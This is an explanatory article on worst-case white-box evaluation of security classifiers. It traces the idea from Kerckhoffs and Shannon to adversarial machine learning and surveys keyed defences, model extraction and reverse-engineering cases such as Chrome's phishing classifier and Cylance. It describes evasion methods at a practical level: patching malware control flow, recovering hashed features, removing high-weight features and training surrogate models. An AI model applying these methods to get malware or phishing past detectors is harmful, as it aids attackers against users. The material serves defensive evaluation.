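# Worst-case white-box evaluation in security: when to assume the attacker knows everything about a classifier

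## What it means to assume that the attacker knows everything

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that labels files, messages, web pages or network traffic as malicious or benign. Security companies and large online services use these models because they have so much to check. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) puts the number of new malware samples at hundreds of thousands a day. Attackers respond by altering a file or message until the classifier labels it benign, which security researchers call evasion. A developer who wants to know how easily attackers can do this has to simulate it. White-box evaluation is the most demanding way to do so, because the tester plays an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and any defences around it.

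Cryptographers have long judged ciphers on a similar assumption, and machine-learning researchers borrowed it from them. People disagree about whether the assumption suits a spam filter as well as it suits a cipher.

### One malicious file

A detector can judge a password-stealing Windows program without running it. Software reduces the file to features, measurements such as the pattern of calls between parts of the code, and a model turns the features into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the detector blocks the file. The developers set the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine the score, beforehand by fitting them to a large collection of programs with known labels.

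The thief needs a version of the program that still steals passwords but scores below the threshold. MalGuise, an attack that Li and colleagues ran against a Windows malware detector, produces such versions by patching the code. It replaces an instruction that calls a function with a jump to a new section at the end of the file. That section holds the original call, some filler instructions that have no effect, and a jump back to where the program left off. The program behaves as before, but the map of its control flow changes, which changes the features. MalGuise tries many of these patches, collects the detector's score for each, keeps the best one and adds further patches to it until the score drops below the threshold.

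A query attack sends inputs to the target and observes its answers. This attack does so without any knowledge of the training data, the learning algorithm or the parameters. It succeeded 13% of the time against the undefended detector.

An attacker who has the parameters can use a more direct method based on the gradient, which is the direction in which small input changes alter the model's output fastest. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's internals. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's error, pulling it back whenever it is more than a fixed distance from the original. PGD beat the same detector 100% of the time.

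The two attackers differed in what they could do as well as in what they knew, so the gap of 87 percentage points can't be attributed to knowledge alone. PGD, as Li and colleagues used it, changes the feature values directly, without having to produce a working program that has them. MalGuise had to produce real files that still ran. A success rate means little unless it is reported with both the attacker's knowledge and the changes the attacker was able to make.

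### Writing the attacker down

A threat model is a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The password thief's goal is to make one malicious program pass as benign, and he has no interest in making the detector block innocent programs. His capabilities are the allowed changes, which are the input modifications that the test lets him make. Researchers who work on images usually cap the size of the change, so that a picture of a cat still looks like a cat. For malware, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the change doesn't have to be small, but the altered program must still do its damage. Some attackers can also plant samples in the training data, but in a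 test like the one Li and colleagues ran, the attacker controls only the input.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) breaks the attacker's knowledge into components: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the type of model it produces, the fitted parameters, and any feedback the attacker gets from the running classifier. An attacker with full knowledge has all of these, and one with zero knowledge has none. The MalGuise attacker is in between, since he knows what type of features the detector uses and can read its scores.

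Even that list may be too short. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) objects that it describes only a model, whereas attackers face a system with other parts before and after the model. In a network intrusion detector, for example, traffic that matches a known signature may never reach the model. An attacker who has every parameter of the model but knows nothing about the preprocessing in front of it has only limited knowledge of the system.

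The usual terms hide these distinctions. Most papers use "white-box" for full knowledge, "black-box" for none and "gray-box" for anything in between, but they draw the lines in different places. Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from published work and found that an attacker who lacks the training data is "white-box" in one paper and "gray-box" in another. One "black-box" attacker has no access even to similar data, while another starts with ready-made models for the same task. Li and colleagues give their "black-box" attacker the feature type and the scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses the term for an attacker from whom the defender withholds only a relatively small set of secrets.

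Apruzzese and colleagues would drop terms such as "white-box" and have authors describe the attacker's knowledge of each component as "perfect", "limited" or "zero". A smaller change would be to reserve "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the classifier and its defences, call all others limited-knowledge attackers, and state what they don't know.

### Worst-case loss

Developers ordinarily judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a batch of labelled files that they kept out of training. In symbols, they estimate the average loss

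$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a file, $y$ is its true label, $\mathcal{X}$ is the distribution of labelled files, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's output. The loss $L$ measures how wrong that output is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over files. In the simplest version, $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average is the error rate.

The worst-case loss, in the form that Carlini and colleagues give, puts one more operation inside the average:

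$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right].$$

Here $x'$ is an altered version of the file, $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$ is the distance between the two versions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the test permits. The formula takes the largest loss that any allowed change can cause for each file, then averages these losses over all files. For malware, one would replace the distance condition with $x' \in S(x)$, where $S(x)$ contains every version of the program that the allowed changes can produce and that still performs its original function. The average would then cover only malicious files, because evasion concerns only malicious inputs.

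The worst-case loss can be much higher than the ordinary loss. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 malicious files, for an ordinary loss of 0.02. If 580 of the 980 files it catches have at least one allowed version that would get through, then 600 files count as lost and the worst-case loss is 0.6. A file with a million possible versions counts as fully lost whether one of them evades detection or all of them do.

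Random trials make a detector look safer than it is, though assuming that the attacker knows everything may seem too strict. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker searches for the failure instead of drawing cases at random, and once he finds it he can use it again.

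Ordinary accuracy is also hard to trust here because it predicts future performance only if future files come from the same distribution as the test files, which Biggio and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. Attackers deliberately violate this assumption. A detector's 98% accuracy on last year's malware may be a poor guide to how it will perform once attackers start writing malware to evade it.

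The maximum in the formula depends on the classifier and the allowed changes, not on what the attacker knows. That knowledge still matters because the maximum is usually intractable to compute, so a tester has to search for it, and a search that uses the gradient tends to get closer than one that doesn't. Any attack the tester runs gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Withholding information from the search will often lower that bound and make the classifier look more robust than it is.

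A developer who is unhappy with the result can try hardening the classifier, which means changing it to resist evasion. The best-known method, adversarial training, trains the classifier on attacked inputs, either alongside clean ones or instead of them. Li and colleagues used it to reduce the success rate of PGD from 100% to as low as 3.2%.

### A rule from the age of the telegraph

The practice of assuming that the enemy has full knowledge comes from military ciphers. In January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's field cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system should not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By "secrecy" he meant secrecy of the cipher's physical apparatus, its tables, dictionaries and machines, and he explicitly excluded the key. The third was that correspondents should be able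 to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

Kerckhoffs argued that the more officers carried the French army's code dictionary, the more likely one of them was to lose it in battle, even if none was a traitor. In practice, this risk confined enciphered correspondence to commanders-in-chief. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy. Elsewhere in the article, he recalls the Spaniard who stole the French commander Suchet's cipher during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

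Kerckhoffs also answered an objection that is still familiar. Some authorities held that a cipher is good enough if it takes three or four hours to break, because wartime orders matter only that long. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every other message in the same key.

The principle now called Kerckhoffs's principle generalises the second requirement. It says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws a broader lesson from the second and third requirements, which is that designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace because every secret is a place where the system can break. The opposite policy, relying on the secrecy of the design as the main protection, is called security by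 obscurity.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the assumption part of a mathematical theory in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", at first only because this makes the problem tractable. Shannon then considers the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. He replies that if the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers is in use, one can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. He also calls the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a system's users must expect the enemy to discover how it works eventually.

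Shannon compared this to game theory, where one assumes the opponent discovers one's strategy. The maximum in the worst-case loss has the same structure, since the developer commits to a classifier and the attacker then picks the best reply to it.

Computer security adopted the idea as "open design", one of eight design principles in a 1975 article by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces the relevant page for a university course. Their reasons differ somewhat from Kerckhoffs's. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that if protection depends on keys and passwords, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough for their purposes. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

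According to a footnote on the same page, people used to military security generally agreed that a mechanism should not *depend* on the attacker's ignorance. Some would have kept the design secret anyway, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and especially raises the risk of getting caught. The two positions are compatible, since a company can test its detector as if the parameters were public and still keep them secret.

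This assumption reflects what Schneier (2008), in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, calls the security mindset. He writes that engineers think about how to make a thing work, while security people think about how to make it fail. His example is a children's ant farm that came with a card to fill in so that the company could mail the ants. A friend was surprised that you could get ants by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. Ordinary use would never have exposed that, for the same reason that an ordinary test set doesn't contain the one patched program that gets past the classifier.

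### The rule reaches machine learning

Biggio and colleagues applied this reasoning to classifiers in a fairly mild form. They wanted designers to anticipate attacks before deployment and to make "realistic and minimal assumptions" about what stays secret. A designer can still assume that the attacker's knowledge is limited, but must be able to justify those limits.

In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) made the case against hiding the model more specific by asking what each of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles would mean for machine learning. He expected a secret design to give little protection. An insider can leak the model, and anyone who owns a device that runs it may be able to reverse-engineer the software. An attacker who can't get the model in either way can still send it queries and use the answers to train a surrogate model, a stand-in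 for the target. The attacker then develops an attack on the surrogate, where every parameter is known, and uses it on the real classifier. Such a transfer attack often succeeds because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

Carlini and colleagues state the strictest version of the rule, that the attacker should have complete knowledge of how the defence works. Even a test that otherwise limits the attacker's knowledge should not assume that the defence algorithm is secret. They allow small secrets similar to cryptographic keys, though it is far from obvious which parts of a classifier could serve as one. They also demand adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, because off-the-shelf methods were developed against older defences and may fail for reasons unrelated to the new defence's robustness. Some defences, for instance, merely distort the gradient.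 This makes PGD fail, although just as many evasive inputs exist as before, and an attacker who understands the distortion can find them with another method.

Researchers have largely adopted this view. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 24 considered defences, and most of those assumed by default that the attacker had perfect knowledge.

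Supporters of the rule see it as ordinary prudence, because secrets get out and a defence that relies on the attacker's ignorance may then fail. Apruzzese and colleagues accept the rule for research but not as a general instruction to companies, because security testing is expensive and preparing for an attacker a firm may never face leaves less money for defending against everyday attacks.

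## Deciding which details may count as a secret

A tester setting up a white-box evaluation has to decide what to give the simulated attacker. Kerckhoffs held that only the key of a military cipher should need to be secret, so a developer who wants to withhold part of a classifier needs to show that this part works like a key.

Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for counting a detail as a secret. It must be replaceable, meaning the defender can efficiently generate a new one if the old one leaks. It must also be non-extractable, meaning an attacker who can query the system learns nothing about the secret from the answers. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the classifier's output. If an attacker expects scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for an ordinary file and gets 1.2 and −0.3, he can subtract to find the vector, (0.3, −0.4). The defender can replace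 the vector instantly, but the attacker can find the new one just as quickly by subtracting again.

### What passes and what fails

The fitted parameters, usually called weights, fail both conditions. Replacing them means retraining the model and checking it again for false alarms, and a transfer attack built on the leaked version may still work on the new one. An attacker can also learn much of what the weights do by querying the model. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) describes an attack that closely reproduced the decisions of commercial classifiers with perhaps ten thousand queries, though copying a large neural network could take far more.

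Training data is harder still to replace, because a security company can't collect a second, equally good set of malware on demand. Queries can also reveal roughly what the data looks like. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a classifier that accepts only a narrow range of inputs as legitimate. Such a classifier is hard to evade, but an attacker who succeeds has learned where the legitimate samples lie, and his inputs look just like them.

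The list of features is little better as a secret. A spammer can often guess which features a filter uses and change or remove them, as Yang (2018) points out in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*. An attacker can also learn which features matter most by probing the classifier, according to *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017). To replace the list once it is known, engineers would have to find new features that separate malicious inputs from benign ones equally well.

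Sethi and colleagues still see a use for hiding the importance of features. They accept that a classifier with fewer features may be easier to evade, but the attacker also learns less about legitimate inputs, so the defender has a better chance of noticing the attack and retraining. That is a reason to hide feature importance from real attackers, but a tester measuring how easily the classifier can be evaded should still assume the attacker knows it.

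Preprocessing settings, such as how much of a file the software reads or how it rescales an image, usually have few plausible values. If there are ten likely read lengths and five likely scalings, an attacker can prepare for all 50 combinations. A designer can instead pick the setting at random from an enormous set, which turns it into a key. Replacing this key takes longer than replacing a password, because the model was trained on inputs prepared with the old key and usually needs retraining.

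The decision threshold is a single number, so it is easy to replace, but it is also easy to extract if the classifier returns scores. An attacker who can adjust a file's score and see whether the file gets through can halve the range of possible thresholds with each query, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. An attacker who sees only the verdicts may never learn the exact threshold, but he can still keep lowering the file's score until it passes. The company can't lower the threshold very far in response without blocking innocent files.

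Fresh randomness is the only candidate of the six that clearly passes. Some classifiers draw new random numbers for every input, for example to add noise to it, and an attacker can't learn anything about the next draw from earlier answers. Carlini and colleagues accept this secret as long as the attacker knows the distribution the numbers come from.

### Randomness can help the attacker

A secret can meet both conditions and still give little protection. An attacker who knows the distribution can simulate many draws, average the gradients and look for a change that works on most of them. He can also submit the same file repeatedly. Sethi and colleagues mention a filter that gives the correct answer only 80% of the time to confuse attackers. If it makes a new draw for each submission, an attacker who sends the same unaltered malware ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least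 once, since $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. A classifier without randomness would give the same answer all ten times.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show that a randomised defence can be less secure in deployment than its deterministic counterpart, and advise designers to avoid randomness where possible. Removing randomness also made robustness easier to evaluate, without weakening defences that were truly robust.

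Yang, by contrast, reports that adding randomness during both training and use made a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) more robust on intrusion and spam data. The two findings are compatible because randomness can make each attempt less likely to succeed while giving a patient attacker more chances. Whether it helps on balance depends largely on how many attempts the defender allows.

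### Classifiers built around a key

Some researchers have tried to give classifiers a real key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) shuffle the pixels of every image into the same secret order, which is the key, and train an ordinary neural network on the shuffled images. The classifier's output is $f(P(x,k))$, where $P$ shuffles the image $x$ using the key $k$, and $f$ is the network. The attacker knows the design and the training data and can see the final labels, but doesn't know the order. Each image has 784 pixels, so there are $784!$ possible orders, far too many to guess.

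On handwritten digits, attacks that raised an ordinary classifier's error rate to between 92% and 100% raised the keyed classifier's to only 9% to 18%. The error rate on unaltered digits rose only slightly, from 1% to at most 3%. However, Taran and colleagues tried only gradient-based attacks. They also assumed that the attacker couldn't observe anything inside the system, which they expected protected servers or special chips to ensure. The defence depends on hiding all of this as well as the key, because anyone who saw the shuffled images could easily recover the key or train a substitute for the shuffle.

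A later design drops most of that extra secrecy. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) apply the two conditions to their own key, saying that a defender can replace it by retraining the model and that an attacker can't extract it from the training data or the model. One version of their scheme shuffles pixels within small blocks.

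Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, defeated that version without the key. Their attacker has the training data and the weights. He freezes the weights, replaces the secret shuffle with a trainable component, and trains that component until the classifier labels the training images correctly again. He can compute the gradient of the resulting model, so he works out his attack on it and then uses the result on the real system. The keyed classifier labelled 97% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Transfer attacks from other models had left its accuracy as high as 69% under one standard limit on the size of the change.

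The attacker never learned the key, which was the order of the pixels and could be replaced, but the weights contained enough information to work around it. A tester therefore has to check both whether the key can stay secret and how much the defence depends on it. Rusu and colleagues didn't test the scheme of Taran and colleagues, which assumes the attacker has no access to the weights. If those weights leaked, the scheme would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

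Rusu and colleagues also built their own keyed defence, which held up better. For each image, it trains a tiny network to reproduce the image's colours, starting from random numbers set by a 64-bit key. The classifier then receives that network's internal activations instead of the pixels. The classifier was 93% accurate with the right key. With 100,000 wrong keys, it averaged about 30% and never exceeded 57%, so even the best wrong guess was of little use.

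Its estimated robustness fell as the attacks improved. When the attacker trained ten surrogate models with his own keys, the classifier still labelled 76% of attacked images correctly. With a more varied set of 23 surrogates, that fell to 37%, and the attack that replaces the keyed component lowered it to 35%. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the defence is robust. Preparing one small image also takes as much computation as running a very large image classifier.

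In *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019), the key is instead a choice of units in the network and limits on how strongly they may respond. The defender records how strongly the units in each layer respond to normal inputs, sets the limits, and retrains the network to stay within them. If an input later pushes a unit over its limit, the system raises an alarm. A manufacturer could use one key in consumer products and another in industrial ones. Checking the limits adds almost no computation, so the method suits cheap devices.

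The trap worked best against simple attacks. On a small network for handwritten digits, it caught 88% of the successful evasions from the strongest one-step gradient attack in the main test. PGD and DeepFool refine their changes over several steps, and the trap caught 64% of successful evasions from PGD but only 14% from DeepFool. Shumailov and colleagues used standard versions of these attacks, which do not try to avoid the trap, so changing the key would not have fully solved the problem. They acknowledge that attacks with repeated steps can break the defence, and that an attacker might discover the limits by feeding in various inputs.

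That kind of discovery defeated a related defence. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes planting weak spots, or trapdoors, in a network so that attacks fall into them and leave a recognisable pattern of activity, which is the secret. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind the two conditions, offered to test the defence after a conference had accepted the paper. He computed attacks on many images, estimated the pattern from the results, and searched for attacks that avoided it.

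Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, came closer to the kind of argument cryptographers use. They train $M$ small classifiers, each of which separates two randomly assigned groups of classes, such as cats and ships from dogs and frogs. Each class's group assignments form a codeword of $M$ random bits, and the table of codewords is the secret. The system picks the class whose codeword is closest to the $M$ answers, but abstains unless the fraction of differing bits is below a limit $r$.

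Their proof assumes that any allowed change will fail to flip one of these random classifiers at least some fraction $\delta$ of the time. If $r$ is less than $\delta/2$, the attacker's chance of success $\varepsilon$ then satisfies

$$\varepsilon < \exp\left(-2M\left(\frac{\delta}{2}-r\right)^2\right).$$

With 500 classifiers, $\delta = 0.3$ and $r = 0.05$, the bound is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. However, the proof covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance, whereas in most query attacks each query depends on the previous answers. Shi and colleagues tested the assumption about $\delta$ on one set of images with two attacks, and don't claim to have proved it. The secrecy comes from shuffling the classes other than the true class and the attacker's target, so a security detector whose only classes are "malicious" and "benign" has nothing to shuffle.

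Researchers continue to propose keyed defences. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) concedes that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the previous keyed defence, and proposes a new one. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), the attacker knows the whole design except for a fixed string of secret bits, and plans the attack around a guess at how the defender generated them. These experiments are mostly on images, so even the successful ones provide little evidence about malware, where an attacker can add whole sections to a file.

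### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

An organisation that needs a cipher can choose among well-studied ones that satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, so it has no reason to use a new one that doesn't. A company that needs a malware detector cannot choose one that meets the same standard. A more modest goal is to train a classifier whose answers rarely change when someone alters the input very slightly. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes even this as "far from reach" for modern large-scale systems, and the theory needed for guarantees as further off still.

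A secret key is harder to use in a classifier than in a cipher, partly because a classifier has to give useful answers to people who don't have the key. Changing the key can change all of a ciphertext, which should look like noise to an outsider anyway, but a spam filter must label ordinary mail correctly whatever its key is. If two versions with different keys are each 98% accurate on the same messages, they can disagree on at most 4% of them. The key can make a large difference only on unusual inputs, and the designer has to make sure that it does so on the ones an attacker would find.

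It may still be possible to build a classifier that is secure in the way a cipher is. Rusu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Garg and others, which argues that finding an evasive input could take too much computation even though such inputs exist. But Rusu and colleagues describe building such a classifier for a practical task, such as recognising images, as an open problem.

Failing a white-box evaluation is weak evidence that a particular product is bad, because a fully informed attacker could probably evade every detector on the market. The result is more useful when the buyer can compare it with results for other detectors, tested with the attacker allowed to make the same changes.

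### Limited access and ignorance

No classifier is known to meet the full standard, so evaluators may want to test against a weaker attacker. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the attacker is weaker. Apruzzese and colleagues print an exchange on this point with an anonymous reviewer of their paper. The reviewer agreed that attackers with perfect knowledge are rare, and considered it reasonable to design a defence against attackers who can only send queries. But the reviewer objected to defences that "only work because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing".

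Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the distinction and agreed that it would be better if every defence could withstand an attacker with perfect knowledge. But they complained that reviewers may reject a paper merely because it assumes a weaker attacker, even when the paper shows that such an attacker is likely in practice.

A tester can separate the two cases by telling the simulated attacker exactly how the defence works while leaving his access unchanged. Suppose a web service allows each account 100 queries a day and blocks accounts that send suspicious ones. An attacker who learns this rule still has only 100 queries per account, although he may respond by opening more accounts. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) similarly assumes a security system that logs queries and can slow down or cut off a user. Suppose instead that the service relies on a filter that rejects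 files containing one pattern left by a popular attack tool. An attacker who learns about the filter can remove the pattern, and the filter will no longer stop him.

The limit on access also needs a justification. A company that runs its classifier on its own servers can count queries. If it installs the model on customers' computers instead, it generally can't stop an attacker from running the copy offline as often as he likes. The same classifier may therefore need a query-limited test in one product and a white-box test in another.

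### Assuming that details are known without publishing them

A company can test against a fully informed attacker without publishing anything. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it increasingly dangerous to release a complete machine-learning system, because this exposes more than the model. They cite an attack that corrupts a model by tampering with the source code used to build it, without touching its training data. They accept that employers may have legitimate reasons to withhold code, such as not wanting to show attackers the whole system.

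Publication has benefits that an internal test lacks. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of DeepSec, a platform for testing the security of neural networks. Other researchers found some of the flaws in its evaluation because the code was public. Only half of the 88 papers in their survey had released code, which they attribute partly to fear of criticism.

For organisations that can't release everything, they suggest describing the model and its features in enough detail for outsiders to build a close copy, and testing the model on both public and private data. Outsiders could then look for weaknesses in the design while the organisation kept its working weights and any key secret. Their copy would also be a good surrogate model for a transfer attack, so an organisation that publishes this much should assume that attackers have one too.

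## Judging how long the details will stay secret

Attackers may learn the details of a classifier even if the company publishes nothing about it. Shannon expected the enemy to learn the system in the long run, and how soon that happens with a classifier depends mostly on where the model runs. Any customer can take apart a model installed on their own computer. If the model stays on the company's servers, outsiders have to use its answers to build a copy or get the model from someone inside the company.

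### Models that customers can take apart

Google's Chrome browser includes a classifier that checks web pages for phishing. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues describe how they recovered most of it. They ran Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, under a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows what is in its memory. By comparing what the browser did on a phishing page with what it did on a legitimate one, they found the function that computes the score:

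$$L = W_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} W_i \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} V_{i,j}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^{L}}{1+e^{L}}.$$

Each $W_i$ is the weight of one scoring rule. Each $V_{i,j}$ is the value, between 0 and 1, of one of the $n_i$ features in that rule, such as whether the page's address is a number instead of a name. The classifier flags the page if the score reaches 0.5.

Liang and colleagues read the weights directly with a debugger. Google had disguised the features by storing only their hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints that are infeasible to reverse. But an attacker can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Liang and colleagues did this using large public text collections and identified 815 of the 1,009 features within a dozen hours. They then had 1,807 of the 2,130 rules in full and another 196 in part.

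Someone who knows the rules can see which changes are worth making. For example, one rule has a single feature and a weight of about 2.52. If a phishing page has that feature at full value and $L = 1.5$, its score is 0.82. Removing the feature lowers $L$ to −1.02 and the score to 0.26, well below the threshold. Liang and colleagues made changes of this kind to 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter.

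Google later added a neural network that analyzes a screenshot of the page. In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues reported in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that they had copied this model out of the browser's memory too. Google had shipped it in a compact format that doesn't support computing gradients, so the researchers rebuilt it in one that does. They then altered 135 phishing pages that the network had detected, and it missed all of them. The 2016 technique also still worked on the older classifier.

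Both jobs were easier because the code was open source, so the researchers could search it for the relevant functions. Some developers also publish the model, as Google did with the weights of Magika, the file-type classifier it uses in Gmail. But closed products have also been reverse-engineered.

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber reported that it had analysed the product and found a strong bias in favour of one video game. SC Media traced the bias to Cylance's decision to whitelist some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Skylight copied text strings from the game and appended them to malware. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger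 sample of 384.

Cylance's own tests gave a success rate of 50%, and it released a patch within three days of learning about the problem. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on security flaws, was less confident than Cylance that the patch was enough. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), CERT expected the patch to stop the particular strings that Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It also thought Skylight's method would probably recover usable features from other companies' machine-learning products.

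Apple lost a secret faster. In early August 2021 it announced a system for detecting known images of child abuse, based on a neural network called NeuralHash. NeuralHash turns an image into a short string of bits, so it isn't quite a classifier. Such systems are designed to give similar images similar strings (*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, 2021). A Reddit user found the code already in the iPhone's operating system and published a working version on 18 August. Within hours someone else claimed to have made two different images with the same string (Tsai, *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, 2021).

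Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, expected people to make harmless images that the system would report as prohibited. He also noted early tests in which an image's hash survived resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation, which would help anyone trying to avoid detection. Apple replied that the extracted version was out of date and wouldn't be used, according to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* found it unsurprising that two images had been found with the same hash, and thought this changed little. A leak can do little damage, depending on what else the attacker has to get past.

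### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the model on a server prevents all of this, but the server's answers can still reveal how the model behaves. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634* describes such a leak in Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it had checked. An attacker could collect those scores, use them to train a copy of the model, and study the copy to write emails that would score well. The entry covers versions up to September 2019 and describes the goal as getting malicious emails delivered, but it gives no success rate. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the same entry on the site of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

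Security researchers call this model extraction. The attacker starts with inputs typical of what the target sees, such as a few thousand emails, and records how the target classifies each one. He trains a surrogate model to give the same labels. Next he finds inputs that the surrogate classifies with low confidence, sends them to the target, and retrains the surrogate with the new labels. He chooses these inputs because labels near the boundary between "malicious" and "benign" are the most useful for locating it. He repeats the querying and retraining until the surrogate agrees with the target often enough to be useful for a transfer attack.

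The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how much each answer reveals. Suppose Chrome's phishing rules ran on a server that returned exact scores, and the attacker knew the rules but not their weights. He could convert each score back to $L$, so each page he submitted would give him one linear equation in the 2,130 unknown weights. With 2,130 suitably different pages, he could solve for all of them. If the server returned only a verdict, each answer would carry at most one bit, so fixing every weight to ten bits of precision would take at least 21,300 queries.

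Neural networks have far more to copy. The image model that Miao and colleagues extracted takes up 3.05 megabytes, or about 24 million bits. If none of those bits were redundant, an attacker would need at least 24 million yes-or-no answers to copy the model exactly. But the model has 19 outputs, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If a server returned all of them, each query would reveal up to 152 bits, and the minimum would fall to about 160,000 queries.

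However, an attacker rarely needs an exact copy, only a surrogate that makes the same mistakes as the target on the inputs he cares about. This is why about ten thousand queries could be enough to imitate commercial classifiers closely. At 100 queries a day per account, an attacker would need 100 days with one account but could finish in a day with 100. A limit on queries therefore helps only if opening accounts is difficult or the company notices the pattern. Proofpoint's headers were a particularly bad leak because an attacker could collect scores from messages the filter had already processed, which need not look like probing.

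Extraction also gets harder if the attacker can't guess the features, has no realistic inputs to start from, or faces a model that keeps changing. Papernot makes the last point about intrusion detection, where defenders change their features and an attacker may have to repeat the work for each attack.

### Theft, disclosure and secret ciphers

Insiders and thieves can get a model without any of this work, though there is little public evidence of this happening. Papernot warns of insiders but gives no example, and a company whose model is stolen has little reason to announce it.

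Ciphers have a longer record. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, describes the scrambling system that film companies used to stop people copying DVDs. Players needed the key to play a disc, so every disc had to contain it, and the protection consisted of hiding where it was. Programmers who wanted to watch DVDs on Linux computers worked out the system, possibly with help from an accidental disclosure by the association that controlled it. The cipher was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key in 18 seconds.

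The encryption algorithms in the radio standard TETRA stayed secret for much longer. European engineers set the standard in 1995, and police, ambulance services and armed forces in more than 100 countries use it, according to Crypto Museum's *TETRA*. The standard itself is public, but Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see the algorithms.

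Researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue eventually extracted the secret algorithms from a radio. They bought a Motorola set on eBay, used a flaw in one of its interfaces to run their own code on its main processor, and from there got into the chip that did the encryption. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) describes the process. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) records that the researchers announced their findings on 24 July 2023 and published source code for the algorithms on 9 August.

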